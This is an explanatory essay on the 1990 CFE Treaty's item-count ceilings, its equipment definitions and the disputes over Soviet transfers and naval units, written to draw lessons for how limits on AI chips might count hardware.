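# Counting Equipment Items Regardless of Quality: The CFE Treaty and Its Lessons for Limits on AI Chips

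## The treaty, its ceilings and the choice of what to count

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It set ceilings on five kinds of non-nuclear weapon in Europe, together known as treaty-limited equipment: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The treaty uses "armoured combat vehicle" to mean armoured personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and other armoured vehicles with heavy guns that are not tanks. Each ceiling was a number of machines, so a tank built in 1955 counted the same as one built in 1990.

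The negotiators put old and new models together in the treaty's annexed lists of equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists the Soviet T-34, a tank of the Second World War, together with the T-54 and T-55 of the early Cold War, the later T-80, the American M-1 and the German Leopard 2. All models and versions of a listed tank count as that type. The artillery list includes a Skoda howitzer with the model designation 1914/1934, and the aircraft list includes both the MiG-15, a fighter of the Korean War, and the MiG-29.

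Governments had to supply limited technical data on each type of equipment. For a tank, they gave the type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight. For a combat aircraft, they gave only the type and name. They also supplied black-and-white photographs, 13 by 18 centimetres, with a measuring gauge in the frame. An inspector could use this material to recognise a vehicle in a motor pool, but it would not have helped much in judging how well the vehicle fought, since the agreed data left out armour, sights, engine and year of manufacture.

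### Two alliances and the fear of surprise attack

Sixteen of the signatories belonged to NATO, the alliance that the United States, Canada and western European states founded in 1949. The other six, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania, were the remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance formed in 1955. East Germany had taken part in the negotiations as a twenty-third state, but it ceased to exist when Germany unified six weeks before the signing.

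In the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the operative articles sort countries into two "groups of States Parties" by the alliance treaty each had signed, without using either alliance's usual name. The groups therefore remained after the Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991. When the Soviet Union broke up that December, its successor states within the treaty's area took over its obligations, except for the three Baltic states, which stayed out. Czechoslovakia then split, and by 1993 the treaty had 30 parties, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*.

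The preamble commits the parties to balancing their forces at lower levels, removing disparities and, "as a matter of high priority", ending the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action in Europe. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (1990), put the Warsaw Pact's tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals at 57,300 and NATO's at 22,224. The region held more than twice as many tanks as it had in the autumn of 1944. NATO had relied for decades on nuclear weapons to make up for the difference, so the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, in *The CFE Treaty* (1991), held that Soviet conventional superiority had also fuelled the nuclear arms race.

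Surprise was a particular concern because, by the Budget Office's estimates, NATO would be weakest in the first few days, when what mattered was the equipment already in Europe. The Office estimated how the balance on the ground in central Europe would change day by day if the Pact mobilised first, using scores that took account of both quality and quantity. On the fourth day, before NATO could respond on a large scale, Pact forces would have about 1.9 times NATO's capability. The ratio would fall to about 1.2 by the ninth day, when all of NATO's divisions in the region were ready to fight, and then settle at around 1.6 as reinforcements reached both sides. Experts at the time disagreed about the overall advantage an attacker needed, with common suggestions running from 1.2 to 2, so the estimates did not show that an attack would succeed.

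By the time the treaty was signed, much of this danger had receded. Moscow had agreed in February and March 1990 to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chronology* of the negotiations. The Budget Office already doubted that the Soviet Union's allies would fight for it. The Senate committee conceded that events had to some extent overtaken the treaty, but recommended ratification anyway, partly because the treaty would cost the United States almost nothing.

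### The area and the ceilings

The ceilings applied only inside the area of application, which covered the parties' land territory in Europe from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains. It included islands as far apart as the Canaries and Franz Josef Land but excluded south-eastern Turkey. Equipment in North America and Soviet equipment east of the Urals did not count.

The treaty set the same ceilings for both groups. The table follows Articles IV and VI and takes the shares from the Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter from a history of the American inspection agency.

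| Category | Each group | Both groups | Any one country | One country's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 13,600 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

Some fact sheets give the wrong figure for the second row. For example, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) gives 36,000 armoured combat vehicles for each group. Article IV sets the limit at 30,000, which matches the preamble's total of 60,000 for both groups.

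The "sufficiency rule" limited how much any one country could hold. Its stated aim was that no state should have more than about one-third of all the treaty-limited equipment in the area. In practice it constrained only the Soviet Union because, as the Senate committee pointed out, no other country had forces large enough to reach the limit. It allowed the Soviet Union about 68 percent of its own group's holdings on average, which left Soviet forces roughly a third smaller than NATO's combined. The rule was looser for aircraft than its name suggests. The limit of 5,150 came from a late bargain between the American and Soviet foreign ministers, and it matched what the Soviet High Command regarded as its minimum.

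The treaty also set lower ceilings on tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery in four zones, so that neither group could mass its whole allowance near the old front line. Three of the zones were nested and centred on Germany, and a separate one covered Europe's northern and southern flanks.

Some of the equipment had to stay in storage. A group could have no more than 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units. The rest had to go into designated sites, each behind a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for repairs, a country had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out, and a whole group could have no more than 550 tanks out at one time. These provisions gave the other side a longer warning, though they did not reduce the number of tanks.

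The members of each group divided its ceilings among themselves, and each state notified the others of its own maximum in every category. A state could raise its maximum later, but if the increase would have taken the group over a ceiling, another member had to lower its own maximum by a corresponding amount. If a state held fewer tanks than its maximum, its allies did not automatically gain the right to hold more.

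### From signature to withdrawal

The ceilings did not bind on the day of signature. They took effect 40 months after entry into force, and in the meantime each state had to work off its reduction liability, meaning the number of items in each category that it had to destroy, convert or otherwise remove. A quarter of the work was due after 16 months and 60 percent after 28. The main dates are these:

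- **1990.** The leaders of 22 states signed the treaty on 19 November.
- **1992.** The parties applied the treaty provisionally from 17 July. It entered into force definitively on 9 November, after Belarus and Kazakhstan had ratified it, as a British minister told Parliament in Hansard (1992).
- **1995.** The reduction period ended in mid-November. By the count of Wallner (1997), in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, the parties had by then made 95 percent of the cuts, though a few states had missed their targets.
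- **2007.** President Vladimir Putin announced in July that Russia would suspend its implementation of the treaty, and the suspension took effect on 12 December.
- **2023.** Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November. NATO announced the same day that its members would suspend the treaty too.

The last two entries are based on Graef's SIPRI Yearbook chapter, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Putin only began the domestic legal procedure for Russia's withdrawal on 10 May 2023, though the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives that as the date of the withdrawal itself.

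### Choosing a unit of account

Every ceiling needs a unit of account, and soldiers were an alternative to tanks and guns. The earlier Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks, which the two alliances held in Vienna from 1973 to 1989, centred on soldiers. The talks reached a preliminary figure of 700,000 ground troops for each side but produced no treaty.

The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms*, a paper from a conservative American think tank, blamed the choice of unit. It argued that tanks and aircraft destabilised Europe more than manpower did, that Soviet troops could return to central Europe more easily than American ones after a withdrawal, and that nobody could verify a ceiling on soldiers. The foundation was pressing for a tougher Western position, but the American negotiators of 1990 had much the same worry about verification. They thought that counting equipment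 would be challenging and that counting people could become impossible, especially while armies were reorganising. The parties would also have had to decide whether to count reservists, naval infantry and soldiers in transit. They left troop numbers to a separate agreement in 1992, which was politically rather than legally binding.

A treaty that limits weapons rather than soldiers must also define how much each weapon counts. The CFE Treaty used an item count, in which every item in a category counts as one, whatever its age or quality. The alternative is a quality-weighted index, which scores each model's capability and adds up the scores.

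The US Army had an index of this kind. The 1979 version used the M60A1, an American tank of the 1960s, as the standard, with a score of 1.00. The improved M60A3 scored 1.11, and the M1, which was about to enter service, scored 1.31. Under an item count, a country with 100 M60A1s and a ceiling of 100 could replace them all with M1s and still be at 100. Under the index, the same replacement would raise its total to 131, and it would have to give up 24 of the new tanks to get back below the ceiling.

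By simple count, the Warsaw Pact had 1.9 combat aircraft in Europe for every one of NATO's. When the Budget Office applied an index for aircraft, the Pact's advantage fell to about 1.6 to 1. The Office estimated that under NATO's proposal at the time, which would have allowed each side 5,700 aircraft, NATO would lead by about 32 percent in tactical aircraft capability. Its air comparisons include planes flown in from the United States as reinforcements, so better aircraft may not explain all of that margin. Even so, limiting both sides to the same number of aircraft would not have made their air forces equally capable. Congress had this estimate ten months before the treaty was signed.

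An index also has problems. The Budget Office called its measures crude and admitted that the scores and weights were partly subjective. The measures also left out the skill of crews and pilots, supply, and communications. An analyst can try several sets of assumptions, but the parties to a treaty have to agree on one. The CFE lists contained more than 240 types of equipment. With an index, 22 governments would have had to agree on a score for each type, and presumably on a new score whenever somebody fitted a better gun or radar. Each government would have had an obvious motive to argue for lower scores for its own equipment.

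An item count avoids that argument but starts another about where the categories begin and end, and the negotiators argued over weights, calibres and the roles of aircraft. It also leaves a state free to improve everything inside a category. The treaty made one modest exception. Of the 30,000 armoured combat vehicles allowed to each group, no more than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles or vehicles with heavy guns, and no more than 1,500 of those could be the heavy-gun kind. The rest had to be personnel carriers, which usually carry nothing larger than a machine gun. This was a rough way of treating some vehicles as more dangerous than others without scoring them. The limits were based on a vehicle's role and armament, so an old infantry fighting vehicle still counted the same as a new one.

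People who propose limits on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, must also choose what to count. They can cap the number of chips, which counts an old chip the same as a new one that computes many times faster, or they can cap total computing performance, which requires agreement on how to score each chip model.

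## 1988–1990: Defining a tank, a gun and an aircraft for counting

Shortly before the CFE negotiations opened in Vienna in March 1989, each alliance published its own figures for both sides' forces. The two sets differed by tens of thousands of weapons, and much of the difference came from definitions. NATO published its figures in November 1988, and the Warsaw Pact's defence ministers replied with theirs on 30 January 1989. Bulgaria's ambassador circulated the Pact's tables at the United Nations in Strezov (1989), *Letter from the Permanent Representative of Bulgaria to the Secretary-General*.

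| Category | NATO's figures (Pact / NATO) | Ratio | Pact's figures (Pact / NATO) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 / 16,424 | 3.1 to 1 | 59,470 / 30,690 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Artillery | 43,400 / 14,458 | 3.0 to 1 | 71,560 / 57,060 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 / 3,977 | 2.1 to 1 | 7,876 / 7,130 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Helicopters | 3,700 / 2,419 | 1.5 to 1 | 2,785 / 5,270 | 1 to 1.9 |

The two sides' figures differed most for artillery. NATO counted weapons with a calibre (the inside width of the barrel) of at least 100 mm, while the Pact counted guns from 75 mm and mortars from 50 mm. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* explained at the time that NATO owned far more of the guns between 75 and 100 mm. The lower threshold therefore supported the Pact's claim of "rough parity". The Pact's count of its own artillery was 65 percent higher than NATO's estimate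 of it, and its count of NATO's artillery was almost four times NATO's own count.

Other counting rules also made the two sides' figures differ. NATO left out ground weapons in storage because, it said, it could not count those on the Pact's side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*. The Pact included weapons in depots. NATO counted only main battle tanks, while the Pact also counted lighter ones. The Pact's helicopter total for NATO included scout, utility and naval helicopters. These differences could have arisen without anyone lying, although a Western military attaché in Moscow thought it too early to judge the Pact's good faith. The Pact did admit to having about 8,000 more tanks than NATO had estimated.

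The artillery figures can be partly checked against the corrected data that the signatories exchanged in February 1991 under the treaty's definitions, which used the 100 mm threshold. NATO's members declared 20,744 pieces, according to *Verification of the CFE Treaty*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report by Koulik and Kokoski (1991). The comparison is inexact because that total includes weapons that Germany had taken over from East Germany and leaves out those in south-eastern Turkey. Still, it is much closer to NATO's count of its own artillery, 14,458, than to the Pact's count of NATO's artillery, 57,060, which suggests that small guns and mortars made up most of the Pact's figure.

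Air & Space Forces Magazine called the discrepancy a major obstacle that negotiators would have to deal with before discussing cuts. Arguments over data had stalled the earlier talks on troop numbers for most of their 15 years. In January 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, warned that long discussions of categories and counting methods could clog up the new talks too. Under the treaty, the parties agreed on definitions and ceilings, and each state then declared its own holdings under those definitions, subject to inspection. This made it unnecessary to settle whose old totals were right.

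The negotiators still had to agree on definitions. NATO's opening proposals took their tank and artillery categories from its 1988 report, as a British defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989), and the treaty kept the 100 mm threshold for artillery. Colonel William Megill, a Canadian military adviser, said the negotiators had gone through the lists of weapons with verification in mind and "decided that it was easier to verify systems 100mm and up", since inspectors could not search everywhere for 81 mm mortars. The threshold also suited NATO, which would otherwise have had to count most of the small guns.

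### The thresholds for ground weapons

Article II of the treaty describes a battle tank as a self-propelled armoured vehicle with heavy firepower, high cross-country mobility and a high level of protection, whose main purpose is not to carry troops. It also requires that the vehicle run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 mm that can turn through 360 degrees. Unladen weight excludes fuel, ammunition, crew and removable reactive armour (explosive blocks that protect the hull). These blocks could add as much as two tonnes to some French vehicles, so without this exclusion a state could have moved a vehicle across the threshold by bolting them on.

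The verbal description takes precedence over the measurements. The State Department's analysis of the treaty, sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), explains that somebody might build a vehicle that did a tank's job with a gun smaller than 75 mm but more capable. The other parties could then raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee, and change the measurements to include the vehicle. But the committee decided by consensus, so the state that owned the vehicle could block the change.

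Armoured combat vehicles come in three kinds:

- An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and, as a rule, has a weapon smaller than 20 mm.
- An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad, but it has a cannon of at least 20 mm, and the troops can normally fire from inside.
- A heavy armament combat vehicle has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, weighs at least 6 tonnes unladen, and does not fit any of the other definitions.

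The treaty defines artillery as guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm and above that mainly deliver indirect fire, meaning fire at targets the crew need not see. A Soviet 100 mm anti-tank gun caused difficulty because it could also fire indirectly. The negotiators excluded it as part of a compromise, because it was relatively inaccurate when used that way. They therefore used a judgement about quality to decide whether to count this gun, although all the guns they included counted equally regardless of quality.

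The table applies the definitions to five real vehicles. The weights are approximate and include fuel, ammunition and crew, so the unladen weights that the treaty uses would be somewhat lower.

| Vehicle | Tracks or wheels | Loaded weight | Main gun | Carries a squad? | Treaty category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-41, American light tank | Tracks | 23 tonnes | 76 mm | No | Battle tank |
| PT-76, Soviet amphibious light tank | Tracks | 14 tonnes | 76 mm | No | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
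| AMX-10RC, French reconnaissance vehicle | Wheels | 16 tonnes | 105 mm | No | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| Centauro, Italian gun vehicle | Wheels | 24 tonnes | 105 mm | No | Battle tank |
| BMP-1, Soviet infantry vehicle | Tracks | 13 tonnes | 73 mm | Yes | Infantry fighting vehicle |

The BMP-1 carries an infantry squad, so it cannot be a tank, and its 73 mm gun is well above the 20 mm needed for an infantry fighting vehicle. The other four carry no squad and have guns of at least 75 mm, so their classification depends on weight and running gear. The M-41 has tracks, a fully rotating turret and enough weight to be a battle tank, so it uses one place under the tank ceiling, as does the far more powerful M-1. The PT-76 has a gun of the same calibre as the M-41's but is too light to be a tank, so it counts as an armoured combat vehicle.

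The AMX-10RC and the Centauro are wheeled vehicles with guns of the same calibre, but they fall under different ceilings. The AMX-10RC was already in service and weighs too little to count as a tank. The Centauro was still under development, and the negotiators wrote a special clause for it. Under that clause, any wheeled vehicle "entering into service" that meets all the other criteria counts as a tank.

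Modernisation could also move a vehicle from one treaty category to another. Norway had rebuilt some of its American M-24 light tanks with a 90 mm gun and renamed them NM-116. The treaty lists the M-24 as a heavy armament combat vehicle and the NM-116 as a battle tank. Both vehicles' guns are large enough to meet the treaty's definition of a battle tank, so the difference was presumably weight.

### Lists, look-alikes and the MT-LB

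The negotiators had classified the existing models in advance and written the results into the lists of existing types, so inspectors did not have to apply these tests to each vehicle they found. Koulik and Kokoski counted 24 types of tank, 49 of personnel carrier, 16 of infantry fighting vehicle, 15 of heavy armament combat vehicle, about 100 of artillery, 55 of combat aircraft and 17 of attack helicopter.

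The negotiators used the term "type rule" for counting all versions of a model together. The State Department's commentary on the lists (in the part of its analysis beginning with *Article XXII*) uses the American M-60 tank as its example. The M-60A1, an improved M-60A1 and the M-60A3 share a single entry, "M-60", although the US Army's index had scored the M-60A3 higher.

Each state chose one version of each type as an exemplar and supplied photographs of its front, top and one side. Versions that looked much the same from outside did not need separate photographs. When a new type or version entered service, its owner had to notify the other parties and send the same kind of data. The parties then had 60 days to start updating the lists.

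The rule was hard to apply to armoured carriers, because armies used the same hull for many jobs. A vehicle built as a personnel carrier might hold radios, a workshop or a mortar and have no room for a squad. The treaty called these vehicles "look-alikes" and excluded them from the ceilings if they had no gun of 20 mm or more and were built so that they could not carry a squad. States still had to report them and open them to inspection, and had to supply an extra photograph of the interior because the exterior did not show whether a squad could fit. The American M-113 carrier had 21 look-alike versions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspection agency. Armoured ambulances were exempt even from reporting, in deference to the Geneva Convention.

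A version was exempt from the ceiling only if the look-alike list named it. The list included the BTR-40 CP, a command version of the Soviet BTR-40, so none of those vehicles counted. Any other BTR-40 counted, even if it had been refitted and could no longer serve as a personnel carrier.

The hardest case was the MT-LB, a lightly armoured, tracked Soviet vehicle. Other Pact armies used it as a personnel carrier. The Soviet army did the same in the far north, where the MT-LB moved well over snow and ice, but used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns. Moscow insisted that the MT-LB be left out of the treaty. NATO eventually accepted a Soviet proposal to make the towing vehicles incapable of carrying a squad. Workers would remove the seats on the left-hand side and weld ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. An MT-LB without these changes would count as a personnel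 carrier.

At signature, the Soviet Union reported that only 1,300 of its 10,200 MT-LBs remained unmodified. The other 8,900 stayed in the army but outside the count, and equalled almost 45 percent of the 20,000 armoured combat vehicles that the treaty allowed any one country. The State Department defended the arrangement in *Article XXII*, arguing that the welding removed troop-carrying capacity as effectively as the changes on many of NATO's own look-alikes. The comparison seems fair, and it also means that both alliances' armoured vehicle totals depended heavily on fittings such as seats and brackets.

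Article III left a few weapons out of the count because of where they were or who held them. It exempted items being manufactured, used for research, kept in museums, awaiting export, or crossing the area within seven days. It also exempted personnel carriers held by internal security forces, but not tanks held by the same forces.

### The argument over aircraft

The dispute over aircraft lasted so long that in September 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, suggested leaving them for later negotiations. NATO wanted to define combat aircraft by capability and count any that could fly and deliver munitions. Moscow preferred to define them by mission and to exclude interceptors, which defend airspace against other aircraft, and combat aircraft used as trainers. It argued that these had no offensive role because they did not support ground forces.

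The Pact's tables of January 1989 had a separate line for interceptors that "cannot be employed against ground targets", with 1,829 on the Pact's side and 50 on NATO's. Excluding them would have exempted 23 percent of the Pact's tactical combat aircraft but less than 1 percent of NATO's. The tables also listed 4,075 attack aircraft for NATO and 2,783 for the Pact, so a treaty that limited only attack aircraft would have required larger cuts from NATO.

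NATO feared that any exclusion by mission would create a loophole. Its worry grew when the Soviet Union reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and argued that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. The Soviet High Command valued these aircraft as a counterweight to NATO's carrier-based planes, which the treaty would not limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history, NATO's negotiators replied that painting naval insignia on a fighter was little evidence that it would not attack targets on land.

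The final definition follows NATO's approach. It covers any fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft armed and equipped to engage targets, as well as versions of those aircraft that do other work, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare. In return, Moscow got higher numbers and some exclusions. The ceiling for each group rose from the 5,700 that NATO had proposed to 6,800. A separate declaration, which was politically rather than legally binding, allowed each group a further 430 land-based naval aircraft, with no more than 400 for any one country. In practice this allowance mattered only to the Soviet Union, which could keep up to 5,550 land-based combat aircraft in the area, with 5,150 under the treaty and 400 under the declaration. The declaration also limited further transfers to the navy. A separate dispute over tanks and guns in naval units arose after the treaty was signed.

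Moscow had wanted to exempt training aircraft because of their mission, and the treaty reached a compromise. Aircraft designed for basic flying training did not count. States could also remove up to 550 combat-capable trainers from the count if they stripped out the weapon systems and let inspectors examine the cockpit and wiring. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations pointed out that all seven eligible types were Soviet-built.

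The treaty classified helicopters by the equipment on board. An attack helicopter could fire guided weapons and had an integrated system for aiming them. Specialised models such as the American Apache always counted towards the limit, but some general-purpose models, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the German BO-105, appeared on both the attack list and the list of uncapped support helicopters. What each helicopter carried determined its category, and an inspector could look inside to check.

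NATO objected to exempting up to 100 Soviet Mi-24s fitted for reconnaissance and similar tasks, because they might be quick to convert back, but it gave way because the number was small. Some NATO countries also wanted to count the Mi-26, a very large unarmed transport helicopter, which they described as "practically an armoured personnel carrier in the air". They dropped the idea partly because Mi-26s were spread across the Soviet Union, and a few at a site with no other limited weapons could have opened that site to inspection.

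### A limit on the more heavily armed vehicles

Within its ceilings, the treaty made only one rough distinction of quality, a limit of 18,000 on each group's infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles. NATO had close to 8,000 of these vehicles when the treaty was signed, which left room for about 10,000 more. Koulik and Kokoski observed that NATO could therefore scrap old personnel carriers, buy newer and more capable infantry fighting vehicles, and more than double this part of its force without breaking any limit. A NATO report of November 1988 had estimated that the Pact held 22,400 infantry fighting vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times. If that estimate was right, the Pact would have had to cut about a fifth of them to meet the limit.

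### The case for counting items

Both sides knew they were treating unequal weapons as equal. In July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that their side had about 30,000 more tanks but that NATO's were better, according to a summary reproduced by the Center for History and New Media.

There were still good reasons to count items. Lippert (2024) points out in *Military Balancing for Future Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* that a plain count requires few subjective judgements and takes little time once the information is available. A treaty also needs rules that an inspector can check. An inspector could check the calibre of a gun with a tape measure, but many of the features that make a weapon better are hard to check. Koulik and Kokoski considered several of these features for tanks. They thought a limit on armour would have been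 "essentially useless" because a state could add armour after every inspection. A stabilised gun lets a tank fire on the move, which makes it more dangerous in attack, but inspectors would have had to go inside the tank to look for one. Looking inside would not have worked for laser range-finders, because a crew could fit them fairly quickly after the inspectors left.

Verification also shaped the rules on military bridges. The treaty limited each group to 740 armoured bridge-laying vehicles in active units. Many of these vehicles carry a folding bridge on a tank chassis and are easy to recognise. The treaty did not limit pontoon bridges, which travel on ordinary trucks and could be hidden in civilian depots.

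The advantage in verification was smaller for armoured carriers and helicopters, where inspectors sometimes had to look inside anyway. Lippert also notes that the lines between categories can be arbitrary and that some vehicles straddle them. Counting still requires judgement, as the MT-LB and the anti-tank gun show, but only a yes-or-no decision about whether a type belongs in a category. For most types, the negotiators could make that decision once, before signature.

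It is less clear whether anybody in Vienna proposed scored units. The State Department's analysis of Article II describes the compromises over the Centauro and the anti-tank gun but mentions no proposal to score weapons. Koulik and Kokoski discuss armour and gun stabilisation as features that a treaty might restrict directly, which is different from scoring them. The Congressional Budget Office used scores in 1990 to judge the likely effect of the proposals, not to write the limits. Scoring probably never became a serious option in the negotiations, although officials may have considered it in private.

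The aircraft dispute suggests how a negotiation over scores might have gone. Excluding interceptors would have had the same effect as giving each of them a score of zero, and the parties argued about that until weeks before the signing. Lippert favours weighted scores for a future treaty, with an infantry soldier scored as 1, but he concedes that the scoring would involve substantial subjectivity, particularly for aircraft. The CFE lists included the A-10, which attacks ground forces, the F-15, which fights other aircraft, and the F-111, a bomber. The value of each depends on the war, so the negotiators would have had to agree on what kind of war to assume before they could agree on scores. Lippert observes that in Iraq and Afghanistan, American fighters built to win control of the air were of little use once the enemy had no aircraft left to fly.

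## 1990–1991: Equipment moved or reassigned to escape the count

The treaty's definitions mattered only for equipment inside the area of application, and a state's reduction liability depended largely on what it held there when it signed. Before signature, the Soviet Union moved 57,300 tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Ural Mountains, where no ceiling applied. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives this figure for transfers between January 1989 and 19 November 1990.

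The transfers were legal because no state had yet signed the treaty. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations gave three reasons for them: the Soviet Union was cutting its forces unilaterally, it had agreed to leave Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and its defence establishment wanted to avoid destroying the equipment. The Soviet Union had to move the tanks it withdrew from central Europe, but it did not have to send them past the Urals. When Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that six tank divisions would leave eastern Europe and disband, Soviet spokesmen said at first that all the divisions' combat equipment would be scrapped, according to a document reproduced by the Center for History and New Media (RRCHNM).

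In 1990, US officials told the Senate committee that the treaty would make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 items. A year later the committee put the requirement at about 23,000. It would have been about 80,000 if the transferred equipment had still been west of the Urals at signature. NATO had expected that same figure, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (1990). Earlier scrapping, conversion and exports may explain some of the remaining gap between 80,000 and 100,000. Artillery shows the effect of the transfers most clearly. The Soviet army moved 25,000 pieces east, and its original reduction liability for artillery was then only 763, according to *Reduction Years*, a chapter of the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists' site.

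The transfers did not change the ceilings, so the Soviet Union could keep 13,150 tanks in the area whether it scrapped the surplus or sent it east. But sending it east meant the surplus was not destroyed. NATO also lost some inspections, because the number a country had to accept depended on how many of its units and sites held equipment limited by the treaty. The Soviet total of such units and sites fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000 after many support units gave up their treaty-limited equipment.

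### What moved, and how good it was

On 13 October 1990 Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, sent Baker, his American counterpart, a letter listing the number and category of items moved east. According to FAS, Soviet diplomats said in November that the army had scrapped, converted or exported more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals.

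The June 1991 statement puts the number of tanks sent east higher, at 16,400, and gives the fullest breakdown of everything that moved. The last column shows the amount of equipment east of the Urals that Moscow then promised to destroy.

| Category | Moved east | Given to eastern units | Stored or kept for repairs | Destruction promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | 6,000 |
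| Armoured combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | 1,500 |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 1,600 | 23,400 | 7,000 |
| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 36,500 | 14,500 |

The statement gives totals for each category but not for each model, so it does not show how many of the tanks were T-55s and how many were T-80s. Moscow said that the 8,000 tanks given to eastern units were meant to re-equip and reinforce them, so at least some were presumably better than the tanks already there. Much less is known about the stored equipment. Under an item count, each tank that left Europe lowered the Soviet reduction liability by one, whatever its age. The army therefore had a good reason to move the surplus tanks worth keeping and leave the oldest ones to be scrapped, though the published totals do not show whether it did.

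### The dispute over the Soviet figures

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, the 22 delegations exchanged books of data at the Hofburg Palace in Vienna. Within days, several delegations suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings. American officials told President George Bush that the Soviet figures differed from other data by 20,000 to 40,000 items. Soviet diplomats replied that the transfers explained the difference and should have surprised nobody, since Shevardnadze had written to Baker about them and the chief of the Soviet General Staff had described many of them at a Pentagon press conference.

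The transfers did not explain everything. Any equipment still in the treaty area at signature should have been counted. The acting director of the CIA testified in July 1991 that some weapons reached their destinations east of the Urals only "a month or so after signature". He also said that some items Moscow claimed to have eliminated were still in the area on the day the treaty was signed.

It was harder to establish how much equipment had been left out. In additional views attached to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report (1991), one senator put the undeclared equipment at about 18,000 items and called the Soviet data fraudulent. He wanted the United States to add all of these items to the Soviet reduction liability, nearly doubling it. He also quoted more cautious testimony from the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, who spoke of about 800 aircraft, a similar number of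 ground weapons, and perhaps a few thousand more items that had not been destroyed or removed in time. The committee's condition required the US government to keep seeking clarification, and to seek further cuts if the president found that a state had held more than it declared, but it did not replace the Soviet figures with American estimates.

### Tanks in the navy

The Soviet data also left out equipment that had never gone east. The High Command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to the navy and created a new naval force for coastal defence. Moscow argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces, including their tanks and guns.

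Article III also exempted internal security forces' multi-purpose attack helicopters and a limited number of items decommissioned after a replacement had entered service. A state could move the decommissioned items out of the area without destroying them. Everything else in the five categories counted, apart from the exemptions already described for manufacture, research, museums, export, transit and the armoured vehicles of internal security forces.

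Article III contains no exemption for ground weapons that belong to a navy. Moscow had some basis for arguing that they were exempt, because the negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces. But all 21 other signatories, including Moscow's former allies, rejected this reading. If they had accepted it, a state could have removed a division from the count by transferring it to the navy on paper.

At first the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items held by naval units and other organisations. In February 1991 it conceded some of them, including tanks and artillery held by internal security forces. Almost 5,500 remained in dispute, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments of the Union*, which reproduces the American government's commentary. Apart from 18 light armoured vehicles in civil defence units, they were as follows:

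| Force | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,426 | 1,080 |

The dispute held up ratification in every signatory country. Lunev, a former colonel in Soviet military intelligence, wrote in *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* that the Soviet General Staff opposed any concession, and that Gorbachev sent its chief to Washington in May 1991 with orders not to come home without a solution. He also claimed that an American officer suggested transferring the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry, and that the ministry's troops later held thousands of exempt tanks and guns. The claim about exempt tanks and guns is doubtful, because the exemption for internal security forces did not cover tanks or artillery.

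### The two pledges of 14 June 1991

The American and Soviet foreign ministers settled the matter in Lisbon on 1 June 1991, and all 22 signatories endorsed the result in Vienna two weeks later. The Soviet Union made a legally binding pledge on naval units and rocket forces, but only a political pledge on equipment east of the Urals.

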